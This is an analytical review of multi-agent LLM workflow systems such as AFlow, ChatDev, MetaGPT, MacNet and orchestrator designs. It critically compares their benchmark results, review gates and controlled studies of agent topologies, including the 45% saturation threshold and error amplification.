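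With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3% on six sets of problems in maths, programming and reading. The best workflow designed by hand averaged 76.0%, and a single plain call to the model averaged 72.8%. On HumanEval, the plain call scored 87.0%, slightly more than MetaGPT had scored with GPT-4 a year earlier. On problems of this kind, a better model without the pipeline could match an older model with it. The best workflow also depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, a workflow that AFlow had found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8% on HumanEval, while the one it had found using GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7%.

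The search results pointed to a conclusion about checking similar to the one MetaGPT's developers had reached by experience. On MBPP, the search rediscovered generating and running tests. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell when it tried a review step that changed answers without further reasoning. In the same study, a hand-designed method in which the model criticised and revised its own answers averaged 70.7%, worse than the plain call. The models were weak by current standards, and a review step with better instructions might have helped.

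AFlow needs a numerical score for every candidate, so it suits problems with known answers but not open requests such as "make a drawing app". It also keeps a step only if the step raises the average score. A gate that prevents a rare but serious accident could slightly lower that average through false alarms, and the search would tend to remove it. Designers who need a guaranteed review would have to fix it before the search begins.

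Later work questioned whether AFlow's workflows need several agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) had one agent play all the roles in a single conversation. The single agent averaged 77.7% on the same six problem sets, again with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78.9% for separate agents and 72.9% for a plain call. Most of the benefit thus came from the sequence of steps. The gain over a plain call was only one point on HumanEval but six on MBPP. The single agent was usually cheaper than separate agents, by an estimate that assumes the model can reuse its processing of earlier text.

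*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, by another group, used AFlow's search to examine MetaGPT's original claim about documents. It compared 28,568 workflows for logic puzzles, using small models from the GPT-5.4 family. In searches held back for testing, workflows in which agents took turns adding to a shared document were more accurate than those without one, by a median of 13.5 percentage points. They also had the highest average accuracy of the six workflow types, 23% compared with 18% for debate, but cost about twice as much. The workflows may have differed in other ways too, and the result supports keeping a lasting written record more than it supports MetaGPT's required sections.

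### From fixed roles to an orchestrator

AFlow automated workflow design, but it still produced a fixed workflow and relied on operators written by people. *A^2Flow* (2025) generates the operators automatically too. DeepWisdom's own products moved towards conversation with the user. According to Cheng's *From MetaGPT to Atoms*, the company released a commercial version, MGX, in February 2025 and renamed it Atoms in January 2026. The makers' launch text on Product Hunt still advertises a team based on software SOPs, but the user can talk to any of its members. The text lists a team leader, a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a data analyst, but no QA engineer.

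Developers from the same company went further in *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which names MetaGPT among the systems whose fixed workflows lead to "rigidity". Its orchestrator decides on the next subtask and creates an agent for it, choosing the agent's instructions, background information, tools and model. If the task changes or a step fails, the orchestrator can create a different agent next.

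With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra completed 52.9% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 on the first attempt, while the best competing system completed 34.3%. But with DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 76% of a set of real software problems, while a simpler single-agent system solved 84%. None of the competitors was a fixed pipeline like MetaGPT, so the experiment does not show how much rigidity hurts performance.

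The orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or give the final answer, and neither action requires a review first. It cannot run commands itself, but the agents it creates can. To guarantee a review, a designer would have to put the gate inside the tools those agents receive.

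## ChatDev: fixed phases with a conversation inside each

MetaGPT fixes both the order of the work and the form of every document the agents exchange. *ChatDev* (2023), by Qian, Liu and colleagues, keeps the fixed order but lets agents work out each step in conversation. The designers choose which conversations take place, and the agents decide what to say in them.

### The chat chain

The user types a request, such as "develop a Gomoku game". ChatDev then goes through three phases, design, coding and testing, which contain five subtasks in all. Design is a single subtask. Coding has two, writing the code and completing it. Testing also has two: a review, in which an agent reads the code, and a system test, in which the program runs.

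Each subtask is a dialogue between an instructor and an assistant, and ChatDev opens it with inception prompts, the method that CAMEL introduced. In the design phase the two agents play a chief executive and a chief technology officer, and in the review they play a reviewer and a programmer. When they agree, the assistant puts a fixed marker at the start of its reply so that the software can find the solution. In plain notation:

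chain = (phase 1, phase 2, phase 3)

phase = (subtask 1, subtask 2, …)

subtask = τ(dialogue(*I*, *A*))

dialogue(*I*, *A*) = (*I* instructs *A*, *A* answers *I*), repeated

Here *I* is the instructor, *A* is the assistant, and τ extracts the agreed solution from their dialogue. Agents can read everything said so far in their own phase, but they receive only the solutions from earlier phases.

This saves a lot of rereading. Agents reread 225 messages in total across five separate 10-message dialogues, compared with 1,225 in one 50-message conversation. The solutions carried forward add a little to the first figure. But the reasons for a decision are lost unless the agents write them into the solution. Suppose the agents rule out online play in the design dialogue because the user has no internet connection. If the solution says only "two players on one computer", a reviewer might later suggest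 adding online play because its context doesn't include the reason for leaving it out.

### Asking before answering

Qian and colleagues noticed that faulty code often followed vague instructions. An assistant told to add a missing library may have to guess which one. They therefore introduced "communicative dehallucination", in which the assistant asks for details before it answers. It might ask for the exact name of the library and the part of the program that needs it, for example, and write the code only after the instructor has replied:

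dialogue(*I*, *A*) = (*I* instructs *A*, (*A* asks *I*, *I* answers *A*) repeated, *A* answers *I*), repeated

The mechanism is active during code completion, review and testing. It deals with one problem at a time, so a program with several faults needs several rounds.

In CAMEL, questions from the assistant were one cause of role flipping. ChatDev reverses the roles in the same way on purpose. The reversal probably does less harm there because each dialogue has a narrow task and ends after a few rounds.

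The instructor is another copy of the same model and has no more information about what the user wants than the assistant does. It can look up the name of a library in the code or an error message. But if the assistant asks whether the Gomoku board should have 15 or 19 lines and the request doesn't specify, the instructor has to make up an answer, because the user isn't part of the dialogue.

### A review that the work need not pass

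A subtask ends after two code modifications in a row that change nothing, or after 10 rounds of communication. Neither condition requires the code to be correct. Unchanged code may mean that nothing is left to fix, or that the programmer can't fix the problem or is ignoring the reviewer.

The software has the same property. The source file *composed phase* controls the review and testing loops. In a copy that a user posted on Hugging Face, the review loop ends early if the agents report that they have finished, and the testing loop ends early if the program shows no bugs. Otherwise each loop runs for a set number of cycles. The code then returns the project as it stands, and the run continues without an error or warning.

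Agents therefore can't skip the review, but the work can move on without passing it. The order of the subtasks gives ChatDev one advantage over MetaGPT. ChatDev first runs the program in the system test, after the review, whereas MetaGPT's engineer runs its own code before any other agent has read it. But this order protects only the first run. If the test fails, the programmer changes the code and the program runs again without a second review, so a dangerous line introduced by a bug fix would run unreviewed.

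According to the project's software page, OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0* (2026), a mode added in September 2023 lets the user act as the reviewer and make suggestions to the programmer. An option added a month later runs programs inside Docker, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. Users have also been able to edit the chain since July 2023, but anyone who removes the review phase loses the guarantee.

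### What each phase adds

To measure the contribution of each phase, Qian and colleagues stopped the chain at different points and scored the unfinished programs. All agents ran on GPT-3.5. Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholders where code should be. Executability is the share that compile and run. Consistency is a similarity score that a language model computes between the request text and the code. Quality is the product of the three.

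| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after code writing | 41.0% | 77.0% | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
| Stopped after code completion | 62.5% | 74.0% | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Stopped after review | 57.5% | 81.0% | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
| Full chain, including system test | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| Full chain without dehallucination | 47.0% | 84.0% | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
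| Full chain without role prompts | 54.0% | 58.0% | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |

(The last two quality figures don't quite match the product of their columns, which would be 0.315 and 0.231.)

The review by a model adds only 0.0027 to quality, about 2% of the total gain after code writing. Code completion accounts for 82% and the system test for 16%. The review's net effect is small because it raises executability by 7 percentage points but lowers completeness by 5, and these changes nearly cancel out.

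The fall is odd, because unimplemented methods were the reviewer's most common complaint, making up 34.85% of the discussion. Perhaps the reviewer also asked for new functions and the programmer supplied stubs. Whether the trade-off was worth it depends on the user. The quality score counts both kinds of fault equally, but a program that won't start is useless, while one with a stub may only lack a feature.

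The changes may also be partly due to chance. All the completeness and executability figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a sample of 200 programs. If so, 14 more programs ran with the review, and 10 more had placeholders.

The system test mostly caught simple mistakes. Missing modules made up 45.76% of the errors it exposed, and undefined names and failed imports made up another 15.25% each. Running the program once reveals such errors, as MetaGPT's developers also found. However, the experiment measures only what each step adds to the steps before it. A system test without a preceding review might have caught many of the errors that the review caught. Removing the review from the full chain would have shown how much it contributes.

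Removing the role prompts hurt results the most. Programmers who were not told to prefer graphical interfaces wrote command-line programs, and reviewers who were not told to look carefully for bugs gave only general advice. Because these prompts contain practical instructions as well as job titles, the result shows that instructions matter, but not that the work needs several agents.

None of the measures tests whether the program does what the user asked. A Gomoku game that never detects five stones in a row could still run, contain no placeholders and resemble the request. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their agents tend to implement simple logic, and recommend the system for prototypes more than for complex applications.

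### Two papers with opposite winners

MetaGPT's developers compared their system with ChatDev and found MetaGPT much better. ChatDev's developers made the same comparison and found the opposite.

| | Hong and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Their own system | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
| Model | GPT-4, judging by running times | GPT-3.5 |
| Tasks | 7, of which 5 are games | From a data set of 1,200 prompts in 40 categories |
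| Main measure | Executability, rated by people from 1 to 4 | Quality, the product of three automatic scores |
| ChatDev's score | 2.25 | 0.3953 |
| MetaGPT's score | 3.75 | 0.1523 |

Qian and colleagues also had judges compare pairs of programs. Human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88.00% of cases and MetaGPT's in 7.92%. With GPT-4 as the judge, ChatDev still won, but by a much smaller margin, 57.08% to 37.50%.

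The choice of model probably explains part of the conflict. On five tasks, Hong and colleagues found that MetaGPT's average rating fell from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5, the model used in the ChatDev comparison. Long structured documents may be harder for a model to handle than short exchanges. But a rating of 2 means that the program runs, so an average of 2.8 is hard to reconcile with the ChatDev comparison, where only 41% of MetaGPT's programs ran. The tasks or the settings must have mattered too.

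The settings could matter a great deal, because most of the gap in quality comes from executability, where ChatDev scored 88% and MetaGPT 41%. If MetaGPT's programs had run as often as ChatDev's, its quality score would have been 0.323 instead of 0.152. If Qian and colleagues left MetaGPT's optional unit tests off, only ChatDev tested its programs in this comparison.

Hong and colleagues' comparison is open to similar doubt. They describe ChatDev's code review as non-executable, although ChatDev's testing phase runs the program. They may have tested an early version. Their sample is only seven tasks, and the scores for each task in the appendix average 2.1 and 3.9 instead of 2.25 and 3.75. ChatDev got full marks for a spreadsheet tool and the lowest possible mark for two of the games, so a different choice of tasks could have changed the gap considerably.

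The results are more trustworthy where the two rival papers agree. In both, ChatDev used fewer tokens than MetaGPT (19,292 against 31,255 in one, 22,949 against 29,279 in the other), and MetaGPT wrote more code.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of documents or dialogue, and each team probably knew best how to get good results from its own software. The ranking depends on the conditions of the test, and either team's claim of superiority needs independent confirmation. Outside testers have since recorded many failed runs of ChatDev.

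### MacNet: from a chain to a graph

ChatDev's group next asked whether a chain is the best arrangement. Their paper *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) introduced MacNet, which can arrange agents in any directed graph without loops. An actor at each point of the graph produces a version of the work. A critic on each arrow comments on that version and tells the next actor what to improve. Where several arrows meet, the actor merges the versions it receives. As in ChatDev, agents pass on only the work, without the discussion that produced it.

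The number of agents is the number of points plus the number of arrows. A chain of four points has 7 agents, a full mesh of four has 10, and a full mesh of 64, the largest in the study, has 2,080.

The researchers compared six topologies with about four nodes each, all using GPT-3.5. The table also includes a single model that reasons step by step.

| Arrangement | Multiple-choice questions | Short programs | Whole programs | Sentence writing | Average |
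|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.3544 | 0.6098 | 0.7222 | 0.6165 | 0.5757 |
| Chain | 0.6632 | 0.3720 | 0.8056 | 0.5903 | 0.6078 |
| Star | 0.4456 | 0.5549 | 0.7679 | 0.7382 | 0.6267 |
| Tree | 0.3421 | 0.4878 | 0.8044 | 0.7718 | 0.6015 |
| Full mesh | 0.6825 | 0.5122 | 0.7792 | 0.5525 | 0.6316 |
| Layered | 0.2780 | 0.4939 | 0.7623 | 0.7176 | 0.5629 |
| Random | 0.6877 | 0.5244 | 0.8054 | 0.5912 | 0.6522 |

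The researchers concluded that a chain suits software development, which proceeds in steps. The chain scored highest on whole programs, but only 0.0002 above a random graph. On short programs it came last, and the single model beat all six topologies. The layered graph answered 27.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options. That suggests a problem with merging or formatting answers more than a lack of knowledge.

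Random graphs had the best average and took about half as long as a full mesh. The researchers suggest that random connections act as shortcuts, so work reaches distant agents in fewer steps. They also found that graphs that branch out did better than the same graphs with the arrows reversed, because merging several versions is harder than developing one version in several directions.

They then increased the number of points from 1 to 64 and found that quality rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. They call this S-shaped curve a "collaborative scaling law". The evidence is too weak to call it a law, since the curve has four adjustable parameters for each topology and the study covers only seven sizes. The output also became 7.5 times longer between 1 and 16 points, and the researchers note that some of their measures favour longer output, so part of the improvement may be due to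 extra length.

MacNet has a critic at every handoff, but no critic can block the work, which moves on after at most three exchanges. Actors carried out 93.10% of the critics' suggestions, so a critic's mistakes will usually enter the work along with its useful corrections.

A graph without loops also can't send work back, so an actor near the end that finds a flaw in the design can't return it to the actor that made it. *AnyMAC* (2025) criticises such designs because they don't let an agent be consulted more than once, and notes that agents in a tree often can't see what parallel branches have produced. It instead picks the next agent at each step and gives that agent context from any earlier step.

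### Think-on-Process: choosing the phases for each task

MacNet varies the connections between agents. In *Think-on-Process* (2024), Lin, Zhou and colleagues, with ChatDev's lead developer Chen Qian among them, varied the phases instead. A simple calculator may not need the same process as a school timetable program, so a model proposes a process for each request:

1. The model reads the request, descriptions of the available phases and a few example sequences. It then proposes a sequence, such as design, coding, testing.
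2. ChatDev carries out the sequence.
3. A compiler checks the resulting program, and the system records whether the sequence succeeded.
4. The system retries some sequences, favouring those that it has rarely tried or that have often failed, since one failure may be bad luck.
5. It keeps sequences that succeed at least 30% of the time, works out which phases tend to follow which, and adds a description of this pattern to the prompt for later requests.

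Lin and colleagues let the model choose the phases itself. They generated 1,000 sequences, of which 350 were distinct, and most did not lead to a program that compiled. Some sequences put testing before coding, and the model made up a phase called "UsernameSet". The process model extracted from the sequences had 20 phases and 72 branching points before filtering, and 14 phases and 28 branching points after.

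Adding the description of the successful pattern raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 30% to 67% for games and from 18% to 46% for educational software. With GPT-4, success rates were at most 56% in all five categories before the change and between 78% and 85% after it.

The experiment compares generated processes with and without this description, so it doesn't show that either is better than a fixed process. ChatDev's own figures suggest that the fixed process does better. With GPT-3.5 and prompts from the same data set, 88% of its programs compiled and ran. The two studies used different settings, but the gap doesn't support letting the model choose the phases. The experiment also counted any program that compiled as a success, so a sequence without a review could succeed and become part of the recommended pattern.

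### The puppeteer: a trained orchestrator

The same group dropped fixed chains, graphs and lists of phases in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025), by Dang, Qian and colleagues. An orchestrator, called the puppeteer, chooses the next agent after each step based on the state of the task. One agent might break the problem into parts, and another might criticise an answer or search the web. The run ends when the puppeteer chooses a special "terminator" agent.

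The orchestrator learns from experience through reinforcement learning, a method that makes choices more likely when they lead to high rewards. The reward is:

last step: *R* = *r* − λ*C*

earlier steps: *R*ₜ = γ*R*ₜ₊₁ − λ*C*ₜ

*r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a score in between for open-ended work. *C* is the cost of the step, which rises as the run gets longer. The weight λ is 0.1 and sets how much cost matters. The factor γ is 0.99 and slightly discounts later rewards.

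With a mixed pool of large models, training raised the average score on four sets of tasks from 0.6893 to 0.7731 and reduced the amount of text processed. Results with small models were less consistent. When all agents used the same small model, the average rose from 0.5068 to 0.6147. With a mixed pool of small models, the average rose only from 0.6273 to 0.6324, and the score on software tasks fell from 0.6653 to 0.6266.

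During training, the orchestrator came to rely on fewer agents and returned to the same ones more often. These loops, which MacNet forbids, let an agent revise its work after criticism. Dang and colleagues credit the loops with much of the improvement, though the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of choosing better agents.

They also retested MacNet. On software tasks with Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, MacNet scored 0.4228, while the model alone scored 0.6061. The gap was wider with a small Llama model, at 0.2017 to 0.4615. MacNet outperformed the other methods on sentence writing, so its earlier success wasn't entirely due to GPT-3.5, but its advantage in software did not carry over to other models. Dang and colleagues add that a mesh of 50 agents can take up to 10 hours to write a program of a few hundred lines.

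The training changes only the orchestrator. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that this limits the gains to what the existing agents can already do. The design also doesn't guarantee a review. Because every step uses compute, the orchestrator, like AFlow's search, would tend to drop a check that rarely raises the score, and it can always choose the terminator before any review happens.

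In January 2026 OpenBMB released ChatDev 2.0, a general platform on which users draw their own workflows without writing code, and moved the original program to a separate branch for maintenance. The old chain is now one of the platform's templates, alongside others for data visualisation, 3D modelling and research.

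## Controlled comparisons of topologies

The developers of MetaGPT and ChatDev each found their own system better, but they used different models, tasks and settings in their tests. A controlled comparison keeps these the same and changes only how the agents work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares systems this way on six sets of tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) does so on a smaller scale, using forecasting questions.

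### A single agent and four teams

Kim and colleagues tested five architectures:

| Architecture | How the agents work | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task | No other agent |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them | No other agent |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds in a full mesh | The other debaters |
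| Centralised | An orchestrator at the centre of a star divides the task among three workers, for up to five rounds | The orchestrator |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, but workers can also send each other some messages | The orchestrator and other workers |

None of these checks is a gate before execution. Every worker can call tools itself, so the orchestrator learns of an action only afterwards.

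The nine models came from the GPT-5 (nano, mini and full size), Gemini (2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro) and Claude Sonnet (3.7 to 4.5) families. A configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark (a standard set of tasks). Testing nine models on four benchmarks gave 180 configurations. The 2026 revision added two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. These used only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7. All architectures had the same prompts and tools.

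| Architecture | Mean success rate | Turns per task | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 7.2 | 0% |
| Independent | 0.370 | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 0.477 | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | 0.463 | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 44.3 | 515% |

The three teams with a check were about as successful as the single agent but took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The independent team, which had no check, did clearly worse.

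These averages seem to leave out the two added benchmarks. The single agent averages exactly 0.466 on the original four benchmarks but 0.455 on all six. The centralised team averages about 0.44 on all six, so the overall pattern is the same.

The study's claim to have matched compute is less well supported. Kim and colleagues report that all architectures had the same total step limit and used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But according to their appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three debaters could take 27 between them and the three centralised workers 45. The single agent also achieved about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team. Since their success rates were almost equal, the team must have processed about three times as many tokens.

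If the teams did have more compute, their failure to beat the single agent on average is stronger evidence against them, and where a team won, some of its advantage may have come from the extra compute.

### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The percentages below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
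|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 0.629 | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.522 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
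| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the traces, the step-by-step records of runs. One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall. The single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the diorite to the crafting grid and craft the wall. The centralised team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third was needed, because looking up a recipe is quick and all the workers could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages, and its discussion was longer than the task itself.

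A finance task about a merger is easier to divide. The single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then spent five more turns following one lead after another without covering enough of the topic. In the centralised team, one worker researched regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations. They could work at the same time because none needed another's result, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

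The finance result is better evidence for dividing work than for review. Independent agents gained 57% on the same benchmark without exchanging messages or checking anything. Parallel research alone could therefore have produced most of the centralised team's 80.8% gain, although the orchestrator probably contributed some of the rest.

Communication made a larger difference in PlanCraft, where the independent team succeeded in 17.0% of tasks and the hybrid team in 34.6%. Coordination still didn't make up for dividing a task whose steps depend on each other.

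Kim and colleagues concluded that the contrast comes from whether the parts of a task depend on each other, not from how difficult the task is. They gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same. The score would be a poor predictor in any case, because they based it partly on how much the teams had lost.

### The 45% threshold

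Kim and colleagues also found that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the overhead of coordinating stays the same.

The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. If *b* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, then in this formula

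effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236*b*

The effect is zero when *b* is 0.17 (0.040/0.236), which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point the effect is negative.

The location of the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

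The evidence for the second coefficient is also weaker than it first appears. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, is 0.004 if the 260 configurations are treated as independent, but many of them share a benchmark. A test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.105, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score passes this stricter test. But that coefficient is positive (0.250), which means tasks that are easier for a single agent are also easier for teams. It does not show that a team's advantage shrinks on those tasks.

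A further check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench matched the 45% threshold in 94% of 16 cases. The individual results fit this figure if one compares each single agent with the best of the four teams. At least one team beat the single agent whenever the single agent scored below 45%, and no team did when it scored 45% or higher, except with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where a team scored 70% and the single agent 65%.

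Chance could produce part of this pattern. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task changes a score by five percentage points. A single agent will probably lose to the best of four teams if it happens to do badly, but not if it happens to do well.

The threshold is also a poor guide to particular tasks. On WorkBench the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, yet the debating team did better. On Terminal-Bench the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, and three of the four teams did worse. A designer can use the threshold as a reason to try a single agent first, but a low single-agent score alone is not a reason to add agents.

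Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, offers a simple model of why discussion might help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that one round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability *a* and misleads a right one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of agents are right beforehand, the change in that share is

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

Discussion lowers accuracy when *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If it corrects 30% of wrong agents (*a* = 0.3) and misleads 20% of right ones (*b* = 0.2), accuracy falls once more than 60% are right. The threshold depends on both rates, so there is no reason to expect it to be 45% for every model and task.

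### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. The first figure does not mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

The two figures are trace-level measures that use the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task-level measure is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. With the mean success rates above, the independent team's ratio is (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466), or 1.18.

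| Architecture | Trace-level amplification | Task-level ratio from mean success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratios at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than most of these. On either set of figures, checking affects the number of failed tasks much less than the trace-level measure might suggest.

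A task-level ratio of 17.2 would be impossible in this study. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of 1/0.534, or 1.87.

A more general limit also follows if each of *n* workers makes an error with probability *p*, the same as a single agent's failure rate, and any error spoils the result. The probability that at least one worker makes an error is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities (the union bound), so the team fails with a probability of at most *np*, and the ratio is at most *n*. That is 3 for the three independent workers, or 4 if the aggregator counts as a fourth, whereas a ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 workers.

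In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives this limit and extends it to teams with a reviewer. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*). In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each makes an error 10% of the time. Without a review, the change is faulty with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers this to 14.3%. Banu still describes the 17.2 as a ratio of failure rates, but warns that it can't simply be inserted into the formula.

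In the regression, the main effect of trace-level amplification on success is small and far from significant (p = 0.658). This is a weak test, because Kim and colleagues measured one amplification value per architecture and used it for every benchmark, so the regression can hardly separate amplification from the other differences between the five architectures. Amplification seems to do more harm where the single agent is strong (p = 0.022), but this result is not significant after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested.

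The clearest evidence in favour of checking is that factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%, compared with a single agent, in the three architectures where agents check each other's work. The fall was largest in Finance Agent, at 31.4%, probably because numbers are easy to compare. With independent agents, factual errors rose by 4.6%.

The orchestrator was especially good at restoring information that a worker had left out. The rate of such omissions was 8.3% in centralised teams, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. But more communication also created new errors. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

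Factual errors fell by more than a fifth, but the overall success rate hardly changed. A team can make fewer factual errors and still fail because it divided the task badly or ran out of steps. The checks probably worked, but the problems of working as a team roughly cancelled out their benefit.

A strong orchestrator could not make up for weak workers. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues combined a stronger and a weaker model from each of three families. In all three, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than the reverse, by 2 to 5 percentage points, but both did worse than a team made up entirely of the stronger model. The differences are small for 100 tasks, but they suggest that designers should not save money on workers and rely on a good reviewer to repair the results.

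### Predicting the best architecture

The regression was also meant to help designers choose an architecture. Its cross-validated *R*² is 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A much simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little to the prediction of scores.

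It did better at ranking. For configurations held back from the fitting, it picked the best architecture 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a formula based on ability alone. These configurations came from benchmarks that were also used in the fitting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it predicts absolute scores poorly on a new kind of task.

They then tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The formula predicted that the hybrid team would be best each time, with a success rate of 0.56.

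| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The centralised or decentralised team performed best each time, never the hybrid, which agrees with the earlier results but not with the formula. The gain was smallest for GPT-5.2, the strongest single agent, which is consistent with the idea of saturation. With both Gemini models, even independent agents beat the single agent, so independent agents may not always perform as poorly as they did with older models.

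The scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench come from samples of only 20 tasks each, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. GPT-5's 65% on SWE-bench Verified, for example, has a confidence interval from 45% to 85%. Kim and colleagues also used the same prompts throughout, which is fair but may have put some architectures at a disadvantage. Newer models have since overtaken all twelve that they tested. Stronger models will pass the threshold on more of these tasks, but people will also give them harder tasks on which a single agent often fails.

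### Five ways to make a forecast

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov varied only how copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked together. They used 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the events were decided after the model's training data ended. Agents could see the market price but not search the web.

In the pipeline, a researcher passed its findings to an analyst, which passed its work to a forecaster. In the ensemble, three agents answered separately and the software averaged their probabilities. The orchestrator sent parts of the question to three specialists and combined their answers. In peer critique, three agents read and revised each other's forecasts for two rounds. In the consensus design, the agents did the same until their forecasts were within five percentage points of each other, or for three rounds at most.

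The measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score is also the sum of three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 here. Calibration error is high if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

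| Design | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Peer critique | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

The two designs in which agents had to respond to each other's forecasts had the lowest resolution and the worst scores. Agreement seems to have removed useful differences along with mistakes. The orchestrator's calibration error was among the highest, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted good calibration because one agent made the final judgement.

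The ranking is only suggestive, because none of the ten pairwise differences between designs is statistically significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that the consensus design is worse than the others, and that most of the remaining comparisons would need up to 2,500. The ensemble and the orchestrator may not differ at all.

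In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's comparison, the orchestrator and peer critique each cost more than twice as much as the ensemble without scoring better. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they deliberately let each design use as much compute as it needed, so the pipeline's slightly better score may come from using more compute.

No design beat the market price, which scored 0.152 on its own. The agents could see that price and had little other current information, so the experiment mostly tested whether they would make a good forecast worse.

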